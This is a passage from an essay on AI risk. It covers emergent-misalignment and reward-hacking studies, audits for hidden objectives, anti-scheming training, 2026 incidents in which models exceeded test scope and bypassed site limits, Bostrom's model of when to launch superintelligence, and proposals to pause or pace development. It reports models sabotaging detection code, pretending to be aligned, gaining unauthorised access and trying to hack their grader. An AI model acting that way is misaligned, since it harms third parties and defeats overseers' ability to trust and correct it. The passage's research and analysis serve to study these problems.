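This makes the transition harder than alignment alone, but also less dependent on a single attempt. Christiano's 2023 estimates also include risks other than a takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI, including the 22% chance of an AI takeover. More than half of the risk therefore came from something else, and solving alignment completely would still leave about a one in four chance of a very bad outcome by his estimates.

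### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments can show whether training instils the values that developers intend, though they can't show what a superintelligence would do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a hidden security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The original model almost never gave such answers.

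Two other copies of the model, trained as controls, stayed normal. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code but with users who said they needed it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not the cause. The likely explanation is that a model trained to harm unsuspecting users learns something general about the kind of character that would do this.

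The researchers came across the effect while studying something else. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that training can instil things nobody intended. It also fits Christiano's prediction that weak systems will reveal problems while people can still study them, and other teams quickly began studying this one. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. It appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and up to 40% of the answers were misaligned.

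Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI then looked inside the affected models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and predicted which models had gone wrong. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model. This gives some support to Goertzel's view that values come in bundles, at least in systems that learned them from human writing, because it suggests that a few examples of good behaviour may reverse a change in a model's whole character caused by a little bad behaviour. The results are harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's picture of a completely alien mind, although he was mainly concerned with systems much more powerful than GPT-4o.

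All of these models went wrong after researchers gave them examples of bad behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues) reported a case closer to ordinary training. It concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The team first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on.

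At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it got worse on every measure of misalignment, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned about half the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own as an agent.

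The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but the other kinds of misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As with the computer security class, the model seems to have learned from what the behaviour meant as well as from the behaviour itself.

Anthropic made this failure more likely by supplying the documents and choosing tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how often it happens in normal training. The partial success of safety training is more worrying, because a company that tested only conversation would have concluded that the model was safe.

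### Evidence that the problem is manageable

Researchers have also tested the methods that Christiano and others hope to use. In 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei proposed having two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, the judge could reach the right answer to a question too hard to judge alone.

Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues tested debate between AIs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AIs that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who had not read the story chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and debaters trained to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. A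 debate about whether a new AI design is safe would have no such text.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model to stand in for human supervisors. A model at the level of GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, labelled the training examples for GPT-4. With an adjustment to training that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It seems to have learned the intended tasks rather than the weak model's mistakes. But it still did worse than when trained on correct labels, and it had no goals that conflicted with its supervisor's.

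In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal deliberately hidden in a model. They trained the model to exploit known errors in the system that scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal, while the one that could only talk to the model did not. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that looking inside a model is of little use. It also suggests that outside evaluators need much more access than an ordinary customer has.

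Training can reduce deception too. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, taught models to reason about rules against acting covertly. Across 26 tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model was more likely to mention that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The true reduction is therefore smaller than the measured one, by an unknown amount.

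Together, these experiments support Christiano's claim that people can learn a great deal before the critical attempt. But in each one, the researchers knew the right answer or had planted the problem themselves, and they will have neither advantage with a superintelligence.

### The incidents and audits of 2026

In 2026, AI systems caused trouble outside the experiments designed to detect it. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

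Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but most of the records came from settings where a model had little opportunity to do this kind of harm, and the final check relied on the same family of models under investigation.

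The rate was much higher in a hacking challenge where the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all of these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

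In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and the other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second resembles the behavior of the imaginary system told to cure cancer. But breaking rules to finish a test is very different from planning to take over the world, and Anthropic did not report any such plan.

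Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on websites and submitting a sensitive form it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and the actions much less severe than the earlier incidents. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The change makes the tests safer but less like the conditions in which customers use the model.

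These cases bear on whether anyone can tell how dangerous a leading model is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists them as misalignment, automated research and biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm it caused. It acknowledged three possibilities that Yudkowsky had already raised: its models might conceal abilities better than it believed, recognise tests more often than it believed, or change suddenly as they grew.

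The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that, as a best guess, the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but they say it removed nothing.

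Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. Good alignment may also keep a more capable successor safe, but each gain in capability undermines the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much greater access to Anthropic's data, suggests that these gains may come quickly. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought that by mid-July Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

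In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard people expect the problem to be. He says the company looks great to people who think care and operational excellence will be enough, while those who think the problems go well beyond that see a grim outlook for every developer. The incidents are bad news on either view because they include failures of ordinary operational care.

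### An estimate of 50%

Irving, Christiano's co-author on the debate proposal, later became chief scientist at AISI and now holds the same position at Resolution. In 2024, TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving* reported that he thought alignment was solvable but that progress was slow. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and said that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He wants a pause in AI development now.

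The two positions are compatible, since a solvable problem can still be unsolved by the deadline. Irving argues that an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor*, a 2026 summary of the essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AIs. Irving says these are very close to abilities that companies deliberately train. But an AI with these skills also needs a reason to use them, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about that part.

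Irving says his 50% estimate isn't precise. He means that several fundamental debates about AI safety are still open, and that people can't expect to settle them before it is too late to change course. Someone who thought a 95% risk and a 5% risk were equally likely to be correct would also arrive at 50%. Such an estimate is weak because two sides of an open debate don't always deserve equal weight, and small changes in the weights change the answer a lot. If the optimists were three times as likely to be right as the pessimists, the estimate would be 27.5%.

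Even one person's estimates can vary this much. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. Irving's estimate is ten times the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. He has worked on these questions for almost a decade, but he has no past superintelligences to check his estimate against. His case for acting doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a 10% chance of killing everyone would be far more risk than any engineer would accept in a bridge or an aircraft.

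## Early 2026: Bostrom calculates how long to wait

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that waiting for superintelligence is dangerous because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. By contrast, an engineer can insist that a new bridge carry only a tiny risk, because people are safe as long as they stay off it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

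Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, where a player who refuses to pull the trigger is in no danger.

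In 2003 Bostrom left open how someone with a person-affecting view should weigh extinction against the deaths that come with delay. He now works out the answer for people who are already alive, and leaves the impersonal view for later. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. The average person would then live for about 1,400 more years.

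If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of exactly 97%, the expected lifespan is 3% of 1,400, or 42 years, which is still slightly better than 40.

The 1,400-year figure depends on ending ageing, which may be possible, but nobody has shown how to do it. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reported a similar estimate from Bostrom of 1,200 to 1,400 years and noted that it was theoretical. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

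The general version allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the risk after it, so that life expectancy is 1/m₀ before and 1/m₁ after. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6% for a 1,400-year life, and from 33% to 67% for a 60-year life. These are break-even points for someone who has only one chance to decide, and a person who can wait for the risk to fall should usually accept only a much lower risk.

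### When to stop waiting

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is currently *p* and safety research reduces it at a proportional rate of *k* a year. For each extra year of waiting, people gain a year of ordinary life, and their chance of surviving the launch rises by about *kp*. But a fraction m₀ of them die during that year, and each of those had a 1 − *p* chance of living for another 1/m₁ years. The gains and losses balance when

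*kp*/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − *p*)/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *k*)

If the risk is already below this level, waiting only makes things worse. Bostrom reaches the same rule in an appendix by maximising the total expected years of life. He writes it as a launch date, where p₀ is today's risk:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[p₀(m₀ + *k*)/(m₀ − m₁)]

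If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then *k* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. The rule is to launch when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. The table compares this with other delays.

| Delay | Risk at launch | People still alive at launch | People who survive the launch | Expected years of life from today |
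|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 61% | 57% | 813 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 29% | 429 |
| Never launch | – | – | – | 40 |

A fifty-year delay makes the launch almost perfectly safe, but in this model 71% of the people alive today die before it happens. The curve is also fairly flat near the top. Waiting five years instead of 9.4 reduces the expected years by only about 4%, so the exact date matters less than avoiding very short and very long waits.

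With other starting risks and rates of progress, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, both slow and fast safety progress favour an early launch. If safety improves by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it improves by 50% a year, researchers finish most of the useful work within a few years. The delays are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real.

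The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that, under the model, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk. In the basic version, this happens only if safety improves by less than about 0.06% a year, which makes waiting almost useless. That condition makes the result less strange, but it still means choosing a 5% chance of a very long life over a nearly certain ordinary one.

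The death rate is a bigger problem. To get an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The two figures are compatible because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. So for a delay of ten or twenty years, the model starts with about three times too many deaths. With a rate of 0.75%, the same rule gives a launch at a risk of 6%, after about twenty years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay in this example is between nine and twenty years.

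The recommended wait depends much less on how soon cures follow the launch than on whether they can end ageing. If it took ten years of clinical trials to reach the low death rate, the recommended level of risk at launch would barely change, because the trials would delay the benefits whether the launch was early or late. But if success meant only 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the recommended wait would be almost twenty years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

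### Impatience, better lives and caution

The basic model gives a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. Bostrom also tries discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%, which make later years count for less. At 3%, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years at full weight and a 40-year life about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The paper's most striking number, a highest acceptable risk of 97% in the choice between now and never, depends on weighting all years equally. At a 3% discount rate, it falls to 44%.

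In the waiting rule, the discount rate is added to the denominator, which lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait. A higher quality of life after the launch raises the acceptable risk and shortens the wait, but only up to a limit, because even if the new life were infinitely good, people would still want to improve their chances of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, they should never launch at a risk above 34%.

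Discounting can also favour speed. An impatient person cares less about the extra years of life a launch would bring, because they are far away, but wants the launch to come soon if it would also make life vastly better.

Bostrom then accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so each extra year seems to be worth less than the one before. He models this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its length, adjusted for quality and discounting. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long would be worth about 14 times as much.

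The next table adds these changes one at a time to the example that starts at 50%.

| Model | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 19% | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 15% | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value of extra life | 21% | 8.4 years |

None of these changes moves the date by more than a few years. Bostrom takes this as a sign that the overall pattern is robust, and within the model it is. But every version of the model counts only existing people and measures the harm of the catastrophe by the years of life they would lose.

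### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom first assumes that people could launch AGI today and that safety improves at a steady rate. He then drops both assumptions and divides the wait into the time before AGI is technically ready and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period, when researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly, train it further and use its abilities to help with the research.

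He expects this "safety windfall" to bring very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. By then researchers would have solved the easier problems, so progress would return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

The waiting rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose AGI becomes ready with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and research reduces that risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months. Under the basic rule, the launch threshold at that rate is a risk of about 2%, so nobody should launch yet. After four months, the risk is 13%. Research then reduces it by 30% over the next year, to about 9%, and waiting is still worthwhile. When progress slows to 10% a year, the launch threshold rises to 19%. The risk is already well below that, so people should launch after a pause of sixteen months.

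It can also make sense to hurry before the pause. If a year of research achieves more on the finished system than on its predecessors, reaching AGI sooner lets that research start sooner, and fewer people die waiting. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It reverses the usual advice to slow down now, and it depends on researchers being able to control a finished AGI while they study it. Yudkowsky would dispute that they can, because he expects some of the most dangerous problems to appear only when a system is strong enough to defeat its creators. If he is right, the most productive months for safety research are also among the most dangerous. Bostrom's model includes no risk of catastrophe during the pause.

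The length of the best pause also depends on what else is happening. AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or start a major war, and a higher death rate would mean more people die during the wait. An early breakthrough against ageing would mean far fewer do. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, without AGI. If the whole death rate fell that much, about as many people would die during a fifty-year wait as die in nine and a half years at present rates. He thinks a sudden change around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse, since new medicines need long trials before they reach most of the world.

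In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test it each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. The average risk is 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

With tests like these, the best plan is not a fixed date but a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, this usually means launching within a year or two. But Bostrom's own idea of the treacherous turn is a serious problem for this version, because the policy would lead people to launch a dangerous system early if it had learned to pass the tests.

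### Who would want to hurry

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Someone with a 5% yearly risk of dying, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should want a launch after about four years, when the risk is 32%. A patient with about a year to live should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that the launch is supposed to provide, so if they care only about lifespan, they should wait at least until they start to age.

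Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst-off, and he argues that this favours an earlier launch. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their relative youth does not give them more reason to wait.

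It is less obvious who counts as worst-off when the good is life itself. If the worst-off are the people with the fewest years left, old people get more weight and the launch should come earlier. If they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, young people get more weight. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. Two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they get a medicine that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The younger one doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives both the same claim.

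He also considers the view that a life is complete by about seventy and extra years add little. This would favour a much later launch, because old people would have little to gain and young people would risk losing years they could otherwise expect. He replies that people undervalue old age because it usually comes with illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own.

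Concern for the worst-off can also favour delay. A ten-year-old killed by a failed launch has had a far shorter life than someone who dies of old age at eighty. The argument for speed also depends on poor people receiving the new treatments. If the benefits went mainly to the rich, the poor would share the risk but gain little.

### People who do not exist yet

Critics' strongest objection was that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Häggström finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the idea that the far future matters enormously.

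Even a small concern for future people makes a much longer wait worthwhile. In the example that starts at 50%, people willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years to make humanity's survival more likely can wait almost twenty years instead of nine, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. They can wait that much longer because their expected years fall only slowly at first as the wait extends past the optimum.

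Someone with an impersonal view would wait longer, since their main reason to hurry is the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by D. Binder that balances this background danger against the risk from the launch. The waiting rule can be adapted by replacing the ordinary death rate with the background danger and counting extinction as a total loss. If the background danger is 0.1% a year, the rule is then to launch when the risk from AI falls just below 1%. This takes about 38 years if the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

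However, the impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it can build technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to spend much on protecting itself. In that case, faster growth could raise the danger in the short run but improve the chance of long-term survival by ending this period sooner.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. At 1% a year, forty years of use would carry a total risk of 33%. Jones's planner can reduce the total risk by stopping the AI earlier, whereas in Bostrom's model the risk comes once, at launch, and people reduce it by waiting.

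The best stopping time in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming richer, they shouldn't risk their lives for it. But the total risk worth accepting is much higher if AI also reduces mortality than if it only brings economic growth, which supports Bostrom's emphasis on longer life.

When readers online raised the objection about future generations, Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct and would not necessarily endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical position, and thinks working out what each part implies is useful. He had already written several papers from the impersonal view, and he argued that this view is even further from how governments behave, since they spend much more on their current citizens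 than on people in the distant future.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation but a weaker one of using the answer to guide policy, because a government that spends little on people in the year 3000 may still care a great deal about whether anyone is alive then. Bostrom had planned to include the impersonal analysis in the same paper, but has said he may never write it.

### More than years of life

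Existing people also care about things other than how long they live. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's models also lack data on the question, because the attitudes to lifespan and risk they use were measured without asking people about the end of humanity.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, so he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. This addresses disagreements about when to launch, but not the difference between one person dying and everyone dying. A person who dies of cancer at eighty can hope that their children, their country and the work they cared about will continue, but extinction would end all of these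 too.

The average also doesn't show how the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people who die in the launch. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would pass his first test, since the average is 42 years, though most people would call it monstrous. His allowance for caution makes the test somewhat stricter, but the result is still the same for a certain massacre as for a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together, if each person's chances are the same.

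Bostrom's model leaves out outcomes worse than death. For example, a superintelligence that served a few powerful people could keep everyone else alive in permanent servitude. Bostrom does point out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, in which case people could tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment. Both outcomes are possible, so how long to wait depends on how the survivors would live.

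A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but a launch would put more than eight billion people at risk, which raises the question of who gets to decide. Häggström had argued in a 2025 paper that risking everyone's lives requires informed consent. He accepts that insisting on everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he instead wants it from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, and Häggström says this omission suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

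Launching a superintelligence exposes everyone to a new danger, while delaying an uncertain cure leaves dying people in the danger they already face. Most rules of medical consent treat these differently, which weakens a reply that defenders of speed could make, that dying people haven't agreed to a delay either. Majority consent would still leave a hard problem, since up to half the world could be forced to take a risk it had rejected.

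### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom calculates as if somebody could choose the launch date. He recognises that nobody has this much control, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to stop later. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Enforcing a pause could create a powerful global authority that was hard to remove.

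He compares three ways of pausing.

| Who pauses | Advantage | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | Needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | Too short if the lead is small |
| One government | Can last longer | Military exemptions, bureaucracy, lasting too long |
| Countries acting together | Can cover everyone | Cheating, or a permanent ban with nowhere left to continue |

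He says little about how likely each failure is, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than to reject one. Häggström reads the paper as mainly a case for rushing ahead, and accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny it. Bostrom does say that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But "swift to harbor" is advice about speed, and a busy policymaker could easily remember it without the assumptions behind the analysis.

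Critics also disagree with Bostrom about whether a temporary pause would become permanent. He suggests that each generation of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, and that the next would then take over with the same preference. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long halt unlikely. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will have strong reasons to return to it. The forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that restarting would be hard because recent progress depends on huge investment, which a pause would probably end. But losing that investment would explain a delay of years or decades better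 than a permanent one, since chips would keep getting cheaper.

Bostrom's preferred strategy also needs a pause, which comes at an awkward time. He likes the idea of a leading developer pausing until its lead runs out, but he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. That might cover the first burst of safety progress but not the year of fast progress he expects to follow. To get that year, rival companies or governments would have to agree to stop just as superintelligence came within reach. Hurrying towards AGI would also leave them less time to negotiate the agreement.

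## October 2025 to December 2026: Calls for a ban and company plans for a speed limit

Bostrom's preferred pause would require rival companies to stop together. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for rules that would slow all of them down. Both leaders accept the premise that Urban noticed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that AI could bring flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", but that "this outcome is not guaranteed".

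OpenAI had suggested a slowdown before. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. They also expected the world to need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect and restrict any AI project above a certain size. They thought stopping altogether would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because it would take something like global surveillance and might still fail.

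### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it went further and published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring. It then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

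Its signers agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

The two conditions support Russell's reading, but they could take a very long time to meet. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more, which is far from a consensus on safety, and the statement does not specify who would decide when a consensus exists. The second condition partly provides the public consent that Häggström found missing from Bostrom's paper, but it does not seem to be met now either. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention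 a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown.

A ban on superintelligence would still allow narrower systems, so how much people would lose depends on how many of the promised benefits those systems can provide.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

Amodei described the benefits in 2024 and turned to the dangers in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that his earlier subject was a civilisation that had made it through to adulthood, and that his new one was the "rite of passage" it has to survive first. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its decision to build AI anyway as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. That reasoning supports keeping up with rivals and gives no company a reason to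 slow down alone.

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted all of them to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He said he felt the urgency personally because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But two things had convinced him that safety research was falling behind.

One was AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that this was the main reason progress had been drastically faster since about that summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers without being asked to, sacrificed individual members for the good of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an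 equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

His answer is pacing, which means slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that these could be verified.

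Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the failures that matter. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing once a finished system is available to study, though Amodei would start earlier.

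By Bostrom's own reasoning, a two-year delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly. At the present death rate, about 1.5% of the world's population would die during the delay. Even if a superintelligence could have saved all of them, and even if only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10% or more, and who believes Amodei about what researchers could learn in two years, should accept the delay.

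### What he wants in law

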